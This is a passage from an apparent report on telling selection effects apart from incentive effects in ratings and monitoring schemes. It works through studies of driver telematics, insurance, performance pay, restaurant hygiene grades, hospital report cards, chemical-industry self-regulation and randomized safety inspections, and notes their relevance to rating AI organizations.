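One problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 100 drivers are equally careful, and each scores either 65 or 85 in a given month depending on luck, such as how often another car cuts in front of them. In the first month, about 50 of them score 65, and an analyst labels them risky. In the third month, half of those 50 score 85 and half score 65 again. The "risky" group's average has risen from 65 to 75, although nobody has changed how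 they drive. The average of the 50 drivers who started at 85 has fallen to 75, but a study of only risky drivers would miss this.

Cevolini and colleagues found a very similar pattern among 498 customers of a western European insurer whose app gave feedback but no financial reward. They sorted the drivers by their score in the first week. Drivers who started in the bottom quarter later beat their first score by more than five points in 475 of 771 weekly readings. Those who started in the top quarter fell more than five points below theirs in 759 of 1,085. Regression to the mean would produce both results even if the feedback did nothing. Cevolini and colleagues explain the second result by saying, correctly, that good drivers have little room to improve. Over the whole period, 30 of the 212 drivers with enough data to show a trend clearly improved and 42 clearly got worse.

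Regression to the mean can exaggerate how much risky drivers improve, but it doesn't immediately explain why the engaged ones in the Cambridge Mobile Telematics study did better than those who never opened the app. Both groups had low scores in the first month, so both should have improved. But the risky drivers who never opened the app became more distracted.

The more serious problem is self-selection, because people who check a safety app 20 times a month probably already care about safety. In the first month, the typical highly engaged risky driver already spent much less time distracted by a phone than the typical unengaged one, at 29 seconds per hour compared with 101.

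This can also make regression to the mean stronger in one group than in the other. Suppose engaged drivers usually score 80 and unengaged drivers usually score 60. An engaged driver who scores 60 in the first month has had a bad month and will probably return to 80. An unengaged driver who scores 60 has had a normal month and will stay there. The app appears to have raised the engaged driver's score by 20 points, even though it had no effect.

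Pinals and colleagues also measured engagement in the third month, at the same time as the improvement they wanted to explain. Drivers may open the app more often because their score is going up, much as people weigh themselves more often when a diet is working. They call their finding a correlation, but they forecast fewer injuries by assuming that other drivers could achieve the same improvement. They also assume, as they acknowledge in a footnote, that the link between risky behavior and claims is entirely causal.

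A fair test would give feedback to drivers chosen at random. Delgado and colleagues did roughly that, using an app from a company that Cambridge Mobile Telematics later bought, and found that weekly messages alone had no clear effect on phone use. Receiving a message differs from choosing to open an app, and a better-designed app might do more. But the trial gives little reason to think that getting unengaged drivers to look at their scores would make them drive like engaged ones.

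### How much, for how long and for whom

The evidence that drivers improve while someone monitors and rewards them is fairly strong, because studies with quite different weaknesses found the same effect. The size of the improvement is less certain. For specific habits, such as hard braking and phone use, the better estimates of improvement are mostly between 10 and 20 percent, but these can't be converted directly into crash reductions. For crashes, the best estimate is still the 23 to 30 percent reduction in claims at one insurer. An older controlled study of company vehicles by Wouters and Bos, which Cevolini and colleagues summarize, found 20 percent fewer accidents over a year with recorders and feedback, though the reduction was statistically significant in only some of the fleets.

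Most of the benefit seems to last about as long as the reward. Claims rose when Jin and Vasserman's drivers returned the device, and speeding rose when the Dutch payments ended. Soleymanian and colleagues saw no relapse over 26 weeks, but their drivers were still being scored for a discount. Jin's result on text-message warnings suggests that improvements can last, so some habits may be easier to change permanently than others.

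There is very little evidence about people who don't volunteer. The Dutch researchers analyzed about one in 40 of the people they first wrote to, and Delgado and colleagues recruited about one in eight from a group that had already accepted monitoring. Reimers and Shiller's data include everyone but can't show how reluctant drivers would respond to a device, because those drivers didn't have one. The company fleets may come closest to showing this, since an employer can install recorders without waiting for drivers to volunteer.

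Teenagers are another group who may not have much choice. Cevolini and colleagues describe a 24-week study of 85 newly licensed drivers near Washington, D.C., in which researchers posted feedback about the teenagers' driving on a website for their parents. The teenagers' driving did not measurably change, and the parents rarely visited the site.

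## Research designs that separate selection from incentives

Jin and Vasserman could use the removal of the device, and the Dutch researchers could hand out rewards by lottery. Most rating schemes allow neither. For example, a hospital that gets public grades usually keeps getting them, and agencies rarely choose which hospitals to grade by lottery. Economists who study insurance, loans and pay have developed other ways to separate selection from incentives. Most rely on an event that changes what people stand to gain without changing who the people are, or the reverse.

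### Correlating cover with claims

The simplest test, proposed by the economists Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié in 2000, checks whether drivers know things about their own risk that their insurer does not. It compares drivers who look the same to the insurer, so that it offers them the same policies at the same prices. If those who buy generous cover go on to have more accidents than those who buy basic cover, the insurer was missing information about their risk. The test does not show whether selection or incentives caused the difference.

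The test uses two equations:

cover = 1 if b·X + e > 0, and 0 otherwise

accident = 1 if c·X + u > 0, and 0 otherwise

X is everything the insurer uses to set the price, such as age, car and driving record, and b and c are weights. e is whatever else makes a driver more likely to buy generous cover, and u is whatever else makes an accident more likely. Researchers check whether e and u are correlated. This works only if X is complete. If the insurer knows about a driver's speeding tickets and the researcher doesn't, the tickets affect both e and u, and can produce a correlation between them even if the driver has no private knowledge.

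Suppose the data are complete, and drivers with generous cover make 6 claims per 100 drivers a year while those with basic cover make 4. Drivers who expected trouble may have bought more insurance, which is adverse selection. Or the two groups may have started out the same, and those with generous cover became careless because an accident would cost them less, which is moral hazard. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues point out in *Asymmetric information in insurance* that the standard models of pure adverse selection and pure moral hazard both predict a positive correlation between cover and claims. This correlation is the observed gap from the identity, measured among people who look alike, and it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from incentives.

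A correlation of zero between insurance cover and accident risk may mean that there is no selection or incentive effect, or that the two effects are opposite and cancel out. In *Advantageous Selection, Moral Hazard, and Insurer Sorting on Risk* (2018), Robinson, Sloan and Eldred surveyed people in four American states who both drove and drank alcohol. They found no correlation between their insurance cover and their accident risk, and concluded that safer drivers had bought more cover and then taken less care because they had it.

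The same three researchers, Sloan, Robinson and Eldred, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. Their working paper *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?* reported a positive correlation and attributed nearly all of it to adverse selection. Both papers use survey data they collected themselves, probably from the same survey. If so, the split between selection and incentive depended heavily on how they modeled the data.

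### How a past claim changes the incentive

In France, each at-fault accident multiplies a driver's premium by 1.25, and each year without one multiplies it by 0.95. If a driver who pays €400 a year has an at-fault accident, their premium rises by €100, to €500. A second accident would raise it by €125, to €625, so the same driver now has more to lose from the next accident.

Jaap Abbring, Chiappori and Jean Pinquet used this feature in 2003 to look for moral hazard in French claims records. *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Insurance*, by Abbring, Chiappori and colleagues, predicts that if drivers respond to the incentive, each claim should make that driver's next one less likely.

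To test whether drivers become more careful after a claim, researchers have to compare drivers with themselves, which they can do by looking at when each driver's accidents happened. Comparing drivers who had a claim last year with drivers who didn't would not work, because those who had a claim are riskier on average. They will probably make more claims this year too, even if each of them has become more careful.

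If a driver's risk stays the same all year and they have exactly two accidents, the first will happen after 4 months on average and the second after 8. These averages are the same for reckless and careful drivers, although reckless drivers are more likely to have two accidents. If drivers take more care after an accident, the wait for the second will tend to be longer than the wait for the first. Selection cannot produce that pattern, because it doesn't affect how a given number of accidents are spaced.

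Abbring, Chiappori and Pinquet found little evidence of moral hazard. According to *Separating Moral Hazard from Adverse Selection and Learning in Automobile Insurance* (2010), the predicted pattern appeared only weakly and only among inexperienced drivers, and it pointed to learning rather than moral hazard, because beginners who discover that they are bad risks become cautious. The same paper cites studies from Canada, the United States and the Netherlands that did find moral hazard.

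Learning is the main weakness of this design. A crash changes the price of the next one, but it also frightens drivers into braking earlier, whatever the insurer charges. The design also assumes that a driver's risk would otherwise have stayed constant, which is doubtful for beginners, who improve with practice. And after one claim, a driver has more reason to pay for a small dent themselves instead of reporting it. Claims would then fall with no change in accidents, so only the score would improve.

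Even when it works, the design shows only whether people respond to a change in the incentive, not how many accidents the whole scheme prevents or how large the selection effect is.

### Following workers through a change of pay

Safelite Glass, an American company that installs windshields, switched its installers from hourly pay to pay per windshield in 1994 and 1995. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44 percent. The records covered about 3,000 workers over 19 months, so Lazear could check how much of the rise came from people who had worked under both systems. He attributed about half of the rise to the new incentive making the average worker produce more. Some of the rest came from hiring more productive workers, and possibly from fewer of the best ones quitting.

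Selection and incentives can both raise output at once, as in a hypothetical branch with two installers, one who fits 2 windshields a day and one who fits 4. The company switches to paying per windshield. The slower installer quits, the faster one speeds up to 5 a day, and a new hire also fits 5. The branch's average rises 67 percent, from 3 to 5, but the only installer who stayed improved by 25 percent.

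With thousands of workers, researchers get the same split by running a regression twice:

log(output) = g·P + controls

log(output) = g·P + a separate constant for each worker + controls

P is 1 when a worker is paid per windshield and 0 when they are paid by the hour. Without the worker constants, g is the total effect of paying per windshield, including the effect of any change in who works there. With the constants, g depends only on workers observed under both systems, because each is compared with their own earlier output. The difference between the two values of g is the effect of the change in who works there.

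Lazear's earlier working paper gives a range of about 20 to 36 percent, depending on what the regression holds constant. These figures probably differ from the 44 percent because they are changes in the logarithm of output. A change of 0.365 in the logarithm is an increase of 44 percent, and a change of 0.20 is an increase of 22 percent. On that reading, the incentive raised output by about 22 percent and the change in the workforce raised it by another 18 percent (1.22 × 1.18 = 1.44).

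Safelite had no reason to care which half of the gain came from hiring faster installers and which from existing installers speeding up, since both were equally useful to the company. But if a fast installer came from a competitor, the country as a whole had no more fast installers than before.

The design assumes that nothing else made the workers faster at the same time. Installers get quicker with practice, so a researcher needs to estimate how much the same people would have improved on hourly pay, ideally by comparing them with installers still paid that way. The 22 percent figure also covers only workers who chose to stay. Installers who expected to earn less under the new system may have left before it began, and they might have responded less to it.

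### Two lotteries

Assigning people to a scheme by compulsory lottery removes selection. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned Americans to health plans that covered different shares of their medical bills. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a review, puts the result at a price elasticity of about −0.2, meaning that patients use about 2 percent less care when the price they pay rises by 10 percent. But because nobody chose their plan, the assignment alone couldn't show which plan each person would have picked.

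Researchers can measure both selection and incentive effects by randomizing twice. For *Observing Unobservables* (2009), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African company that made small loans, typically at 200 percent annual interest. In 2003 the company wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records, offering each a randomly chosen interest rate. After approving the loans, it told a randomly chosen group of borrowers that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had promised.

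| | Offered the high rate | Offered the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Charged the high rate | A | (nobody) |
| Charged the low rate | B | C |

Groups A and B both responded to a letter offering the high rate, so on average they are the same kind of people, but only A was charged that rate. If A defaults more often than B, the higher rate must have caused the extra defaults, which is moral hazard. Groups B and C both pay the low rate and so have the same incentive to repay, but people in B were willing to borrow at the high rate, while people in C had only agreed to the low one. If B defaults more often than C, the high rate attracted riskier borrowers, which is adverse selection. There is no fourth group because the company never raised a rate after promising a lower one.

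This design depends on the reduction being a surprise. If people had expected it, those in groups A and B would have decided whether to apply based on the rate they expected rather than the one in the letter. Karlan and Zinman checked that neither clients' decisions to apply nor loan officers' decisions to approve them were related to the hidden rate. No approved applicant turned the loan down.

In a further lottery, the lender promised about half of the borrowers that they would keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they kept up their repayments. This promise had the clearest effect. Borrowers who received it defaulted 13 to 21 percent less than average, depending on how the researchers measured default. A lower rate on the current loan had a much weaker effect, which was marginally significant in one of eight versions of the analysis and not significant in the rest. This is probably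 because borrowers keep the low rate on a current loan whether or not they repay it, but lose the promised low rate on future loans if they default. People who had accepted high-rate offers defaulted slightly more often in all eight versions, but the difference was never statistically significant.

Karlan and Zinman found good evidence of moral hazard among the 4,348 people who borrowed, but only weak evidence of selection. The evidence of selection may be weak partly because the borrowers were all former clients with good records, and the company had already weeded out many bad risks. Karlan and Zinman note that selection may be stronger among strangers, but they could hardly test this because only one person borrowed out of 3,000 the company wrote to from a purchased mailing list.

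"Selection" also has a narrower meaning in Karlan and Zinman's experiment than in the identity. They compared people who accepted one offer with people who accepted another. More than nine in ten of those who got a letter did not apply, and the experiment provides no data on how they would have repaid.

*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with Rwandan primary school teachers, but this one filled all four cells. It compared two contracts of equal expected cost. The performance contract paid 100,000 francs, about 15 percent of a year's salary, to the top fifth of teachers. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' learning and half from the teacher's attendance, lesson plans and classroom practice. The fixed contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs.

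The researchers first assigned 18 local job markets to advertisements for either fixed pay or performance pay, with a mixture of the two in four markets. After the new teachers had started, the researchers assigned the contracts again, this time by school, across 164 schools. As a result, some teachers who had applied for one contract worked under the other. Every recruit who stayed through the year also got 80,000 francs, so that nobody would lose out from the change.

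Comparing teachers who worked under the same contract but had answered different advertisements gives the selection effect. Comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts gives the incentive effect. The figures below are effects on pupils' test scores, in standard deviations:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay in the advertisement (selection) | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
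| Performance pay in the job (incentive) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The incentive effect is clear in the second year and over both years together. In the abstract, Leaver and colleagues add the second-year figures for selection and incentives to get a total effect of 0.20. But the selection effect of 0.04 has a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16, so it may well be zero. The experiment had only 18 job markets, so it measured the effect of the advertisements much less precisely than a study with hundreds of markets could have.

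Performance pay did attract teachers who differed in one respect. At the start, the researchers gave each recruit 2,000 francs and asked how much they wanted to spend on school supplies for pupils. Those who had answered the performance-pay advertisements gave a share about 10 percentage points smaller, which fits critics' worry that such schemes attract people who are in it for the money. These teachers' pupils still learned at least as much as the other recruits' pupils.

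Two lotteries are probably the best design when someone can arrange them. But the organizer has to surprise people who have already signed up, and can't leave them worse off. This costs money and won't work on the same people many times.

### Cutoffs and compulsion

When researchers can't assign ratings by lottery, a scheme's rules sometimes come close to doing so. Suppose a city gives restaurants an A if they score at least 70 in an inspection and a B if they score less. A restaurant with 69 is much like one with 70, and a single dirty shelf may account for the difference. If restaurants just above the cutoff later have more or fewer cases of food poisoning than those just below it, the letter is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

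Comparing restaurants just above and just below a grade cutoff assumes that they cannot control their scores precisely enough to choose a side. When they can, scores bunch just above the cutoff, and selection biases the comparison. In a hypothetical example, 50 restaurants score 69 and 50 score 70. In each group, half are diligent and cause 2 complaints a year each, and half are careless and cause 6, so both groups average 4. Then 20 of the diligent restaurants at 69 appeal and get an extra point. The 30 left at 69 are mostly careless and average 5.3 complaints, while the 70 restaurants now at 70 average 3.4. A researcher would find a gap of almost 2 complaints even though the grades had not changed any restaurant's kitchen practices.

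In this case the researcher would have a warning, because 30 restaurants fall on one side of the cutoff and 70 on the other, where one would expect roughly equal numbers. The bunching suggests that restaurants care about the grade. But they may have earned the extra point by cleaning the kitchen or by arguing with the inspector, and the scores look the same either way.

A cutoff can also change who stays. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff used this kind of design to study Washington, D.C.'s teacher evaluations, which carry financial incentives. As Leaver and colleagues summarize, low-performing teachers became more likely to quit voluntarily, and a later study found that better performers replaced them. That is good for the schools, but anyone who looked only at the teachers who stayed would have to separate real improvement from the effect of the weakest teachers leaving.

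The estimate also applies only to restaurants near the cutoff. A restaurant that narrowly missed an A may have a stronger reason to improve than one that scored 40.

When a law makes a scheme compulsory, nobody chooses to join, so a researcher can measure the scheme's effect on everyone, including those who would rather not join. The usual method is difference-in-differences, with places that have no such law as the comparison group. If the law covers the whole country on the same day, there may be no comparison group.

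Legislators also tend to act after a run of disasters. Accidents would probably have fallen anyway through regression to the mean, but the law will get the credit. If the law requires companies to report accidents they used to keep quiet about, recorded accidents will rise even as actual ones fall.

A legal requirement doesn't entirely remove selection either, because companies can close, move or restructure to escape it. If the law applies to companies with 50 or more employees, some will stop hiring at 49, which is another example of bunching. A researcher should therefore group companies by the size they were before anyone knew about the law, and keep following the ones that shrank or left.

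### People who join because they can improve

People may join a scheme because they expect to respond more to it, as well as because they are safer or riskier. Economists call this selection on responsiveness. In *Selection on Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied it among employees of one company that had changed the health plans it offered. Employees who chose more generous cover also seemed to increase their use of medical care more in response to it.

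Suppose a company has two employees on a generous health plan. One spends $5,000 a year on medical care but would spend only $3,000 under a plan with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts. The other spends $3,000 under either plan. Moving both to the high-deductible plan would reduce spending by an average of $1,000 per person. But if the company makes that plan optional and offers a lower premium for choosing it, the employee whose spending wouldn't change has more reason to switch, and the one who would cut back has more reason to stay. If both do so, spending doesn't fall. Einav and colleagues found that ignoring this selection on responsiveness could lead to overestimates of how much a high-deductible option would reduce spending.

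In a safety scheme, the people who respond most may be the first to join. Suppose an insurer pays drivers $10 a year for each percentage point by which they reduce their accident risk, and that three drivers differ only in how hard they find it to improve:

| | Cut in risk | Payment | Cost of the effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds it easy | 30% | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| Finds it harder | 20% | $200 | $100 | $100 |
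| Finds it hardest | 10% | $100 | $50 | $50 |

If each of the three drivers would pay $93 to avoid being monitored, like the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's study, only the two who gain $150 and $100 will join. Those two cut their risk by an average of 25 percent. If the law made all three join on the same terms, the average would be 20 percent, so the volunteers' figure overstates how much the scheme would reduce risk if everyone joined.

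When few customers participate, monitoring's effect on participants can differ greatly from its average effect on all customers. In the states that Jin and Vasserman modeled, 15 percent of customers completed monitoring. Nobody knows how much it would reduce claims among the other 85 percent, but if it cuts participants' claims by 23 percent and would cut the others' by half as much, making it compulsory would cut claims by about 13 percent overall.

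The bias can also go the other way. Most schemes pay drivers for being safe rather than for becoming safer, so they attract careful drivers who have little left to improve, and the volunteers' gains understate what reluctant drivers could achieve. The evidence that people choose schemes according to how much they will respond is mixed. Leaver and colleagues found that the Rwandan teachers who had applied for performance pay responded to it slightly less than the others, if anything. Their confidence interval, from −0.17 to 0.09 standard deviations, is too wide to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

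Without compelling people to join, an insurer could learn more by randomly varying how much it pays people to sign up. In the example, a payment of $50 would bring in the driver who improves by only 10 percent, and the members' average improvement would fall to 20 percent. If people who join only for a large payment improve less than those who join for a small one, people who refuse even the large payment would probably improve less still.

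## What public ratings and inspections did to other industries

AI ratings grade organizations, so studies of rated organizations are closer to the AI case than studies of telematics, which scores drivers. Drivers raise their scores mainly by driving more carefully, but organizations have more options. A restaurant can clean its kitchen or plead with the inspector, and a hospital can improve its surgery or operate on healthier patients. The most useful studies measure harm in a way that the organization and its assessor can't easily influence.

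### Letter grades in Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. From January 1998 every restaurant received a card after its next inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Inspectors had been visiting these restaurants for years, so the change was that customers could now see the results. No restaurant could opt out of the grading, which removes the selection effect. (In cities that had not yet adopted the county's rule, owners could choose whether to display the card.)

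Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Average hygiene scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but changes in the scoring rules accounted for roughly 10 of those 15 points. They attributed an increase of 4.4 points to compulsory display of grade cards and 3.3 points to voluntary display. Customers seem to have responded to the cards. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C.

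Some of the improvement in scores probably didn't reflect better hygiene. Before the grade cards, the distribution of scores was smooth, but afterward a large number of restaurants got exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have fallen a point or two short.

They therefore looked at hospital admissions, which restaurant inspectors don't control. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13 percent in Los Angeles County and rose by 3 percent in the rest of California. Using their full model, which also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a comparison, they estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced food-related admissions by 20 percent. They adjusted for changes in revenue, because customers moving to cleaner restaurants could have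 caused the entire fall, and concluded that restaurants must also have become cleaner.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the drop in illness in 61 percent of the debates it identified over adopting grading.

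### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues began to question the finding while designing a trial of restaurant grading for Seattle. They noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and collected decades of reports of laboratory-confirmed illness.

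The longer records revealed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California and peaked in the mid-1990s, and its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases were already falling when the grade cards arrived, and they fell just as fast in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
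|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. The model showed a 24 to 27 percent drop in admissions, the same as for Los Angeles in their data.

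They also found that the original model wrongly assumed that admissions for food-related illness and for other digestive illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Food-related admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both places, so there is no effect left to attribute to the grades. But when the rest of Southern California is the comparison group, the original model averages the region's two trends into a single decline of about 5 percent, which makes the 17 percent drop in Los Angeles look exceptional.

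Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but accept that there was no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggest this may be because the Los Angeles grades also made food safer in the rest of the region.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that Southern California covers 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about as far from Los Angeles as Hartford is from New York. Spillovers should also have been weaker and later than the effect in Los Angeles, where inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. But the model shows a drop of the same size everywhere in the first quarter of 1998. They report that Jin and Leslie now consider the results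 from the corrected model more trustworthy.

The remaining dispute is therefore about why illness fell throughout Southern California, and the end of the outbreak explains that much better than restaurant grades in one county. Nobody in this exchange has challenged the findings on scores and revenue. The reanalysis also did not prove that the grades had no effect on health. With Southern California as the comparison, the corrected estimate is close to zero, but its margin of error is nearly 20 percent in either direction.

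### A randomized rollout in Seattle

The trial that prompted the reanalysis gives a more precise answer. King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant ratings in 2017. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) explains that the researchers could not assign ratings to individual restaurants at random, because health officials can rarely trace an illness to the place where the patient ate. Of 3,280 complaints from the public between 2011 and 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 to a particular restaurant.

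The county also insisted that every area have ratings by the end of the year. The researchers therefore divided it into four regions with similar histories of food poisoning and drew lots to decide which region would start in each quarter. If ratings reduce illness, cases should fall first in the region that starts first. Economists call this staggered start a stepped-wedge design.

Reported illnesses did not fall. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.15 cases per 10,000 people, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.44. The county normally has about one case per 10,000 people each quarter, so the lower end of the interval corresponds to a reduction of about 7 percent. These figures make a 20 percent reduction very unlikely. However, the trial could detect only fast effects, because by the last quarter of 2017 there were no regions without ratings left for comparison.

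Handan-Nader and colleagues also sent a separate team of inspectors, partly trained by the federal Food and Drug Administration, to watch how restaurants handled food. The team issued no grades or reports, so it had no reason to go easy on anyone. It saw no appreciable change in food handling after the ratings began. But the county's own inspectors may have become less willing to record serious violations for the same practices, so an analyst with only their records might have concluded that kitchens had improved.

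*Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious problems with how grading worked in practice, including wide differences between inspectors in New York. King County tried to avoid the known weaknesses of grading by basing each rating on four inspections rather than one and adjusting for how strict inspectors were in different areas.

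The Los Angeles studies and the Seattle trial measured only the effect of publishing inspection results. They did not test whether inspections themselves work, because restaurants in both places already faced inspections and could already lose permission to operate.

Publishing scores can still hurt a business. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to get another. They may have become cleaner, but the evidence is again an inspector's score.

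### Hospitals that could choose their patients

In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), Leslie warned that the restaurant result might not carry over to health plans, which could change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them. There was already evidence that hospitals had responded harmfully to ratings.

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Hospitals could not opt out. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that don't appear in a database. Bypass surgery is usually planned in advance, so a surgeon who expects a patient to do worse than the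 adjustment predicts can decline to operate.

Early studies of New York reported dramatic improvements in the quality of care. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that these studies looked only at patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate after surgery can fall while more people die overall.

Suppose a state has 1,000 heart patients, 200 of them very sick. With surgery, 10 percent of the very sick and 2 percent of the others die. Without it, 20 percent and 3 percent die. At first, surgeons operate on all 200 very sick patients and 400 of the others. After the state starts publishing death rates, they operate on 100 of the very sick and 600 of the others:

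| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients who had surgery | 28 of 600 (4.7%) | 22 of 700 (3.1%) |
| Deaths among patients who did not | 12 of 400 | 26 of 300 |
| All deaths | 40 | 48 |

The published death rate falls by a third, although no surgeon has become more skilled and eight more people have died. Perfect adjustment for how ill patients were would reveal this, but the states could adjust only for what their databases recorded.

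To get around the problem, Dranove and colleagues studied everyone over 65 who went to a hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so surgeons have little influence over who is in this group. Using records from Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, they compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994. They measured how sick patients had been by what hospitals spent on them in the year before the heart attack.

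Among patients who had bypass surgery, that earlier spending fell by 7 percent in New York and Pennsylvania between 1990 and 1994 and barely changed elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, it rose by similar amounts in both groups of states. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were therefore operating on healthier people, even though older people with heart trouble there had not become healthier overall. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

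A heart attack patient's chance of having bypass surgery within a year also rose, by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from a base of about 13 percent. The whole increase was among patients who had not been in a hospital the year before. The report cards helped some patients, because more of the sickest went to teaching hospitals, which, as NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes, may be better equipped for complex cases. But overall, the report cards raised spending and worsened health, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

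This estimate covers every effect of the report cards on heart attack patients, including any real improvement in surgery. It depends on the two states otherwise following the same trends as the rest of the country. The data end two years after Pennsylvania's first report, so improvements that took hospitals longer would not appear.

Deaths are very hard to fake, but the hospitals could lower their death rates by changing which patients they treated. Any rated organization that decides which cases count toward its score can do the same.

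### A voluntary code for chemical companies

Restaurants and hospitals had to accept their ratings, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program was voluntary. The industry's American trade association started it in the late 1980s, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of good practice on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbors, though a company could avoid the promise by staying out of the association. For more than a decade, the program did not require outside checks on whether members kept the promise.

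*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members, which is adverse selection. Members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

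Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this adverse selection in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. A company enrolls all of its plants at once, so whether a plant is in the program can depend on the company's other plants. They used the characteristics of those other plants to predict membership, then compared otherwise similar plants with different predictions. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. Over the same period, pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year.

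This approach fails if the sister plants are linked to a plant's pollution in some other way, for example because one careless head office runs them all. Both studies also rely on self-reported emissions. If members measured their pollution more honestly than other companies did, they would look dirtier by comparison than they were.

A companion study of accidents by the same two researchers was much more favorable, estimating that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 70 percent. Both results could be right. An explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so a company might follow the safety codes out of self-interest and neglect the rest.

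The pattern is consistent with dirty companies joining for cover, since a heavy polluter has the most to gain from a respectable badge that is easy to get. But emissions records can't show motives, and large, conspicuous companies may have joined because they were under the most public pressure to improve. Either way, without outside checks or penalties, the public could learn very little from membership about how clean a company was.

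### Inspectors and auditors assigned by lottery

Two studies relied on random selection. California's workplace safety agency picks some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have picked but didn't.

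Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (confidence interval about 2 to 16 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. Inspections did not detectably reduce employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

The injury figures came from claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work, not from the safety inspectors. Employers could still discourage workers from claiming, but the cost of claims fell by a larger percentage than their number. If employers had merely hidden injuries, one would expect the reverse, because a sprained wrist is easier to hide than a crushed hand.

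This is an incentive effect, and it applies to every workplace eligible for a random inspection, not just to volunteers. It includes more than the fear of a fine, because an inspector may also point out hazards the employer had missed. The estimate probably understates the agency's full effect, since uninspected workplaces may have been more careful because they knew an inspector might come.

The other experiment changed the assessors. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with the state's environmental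 regulator.

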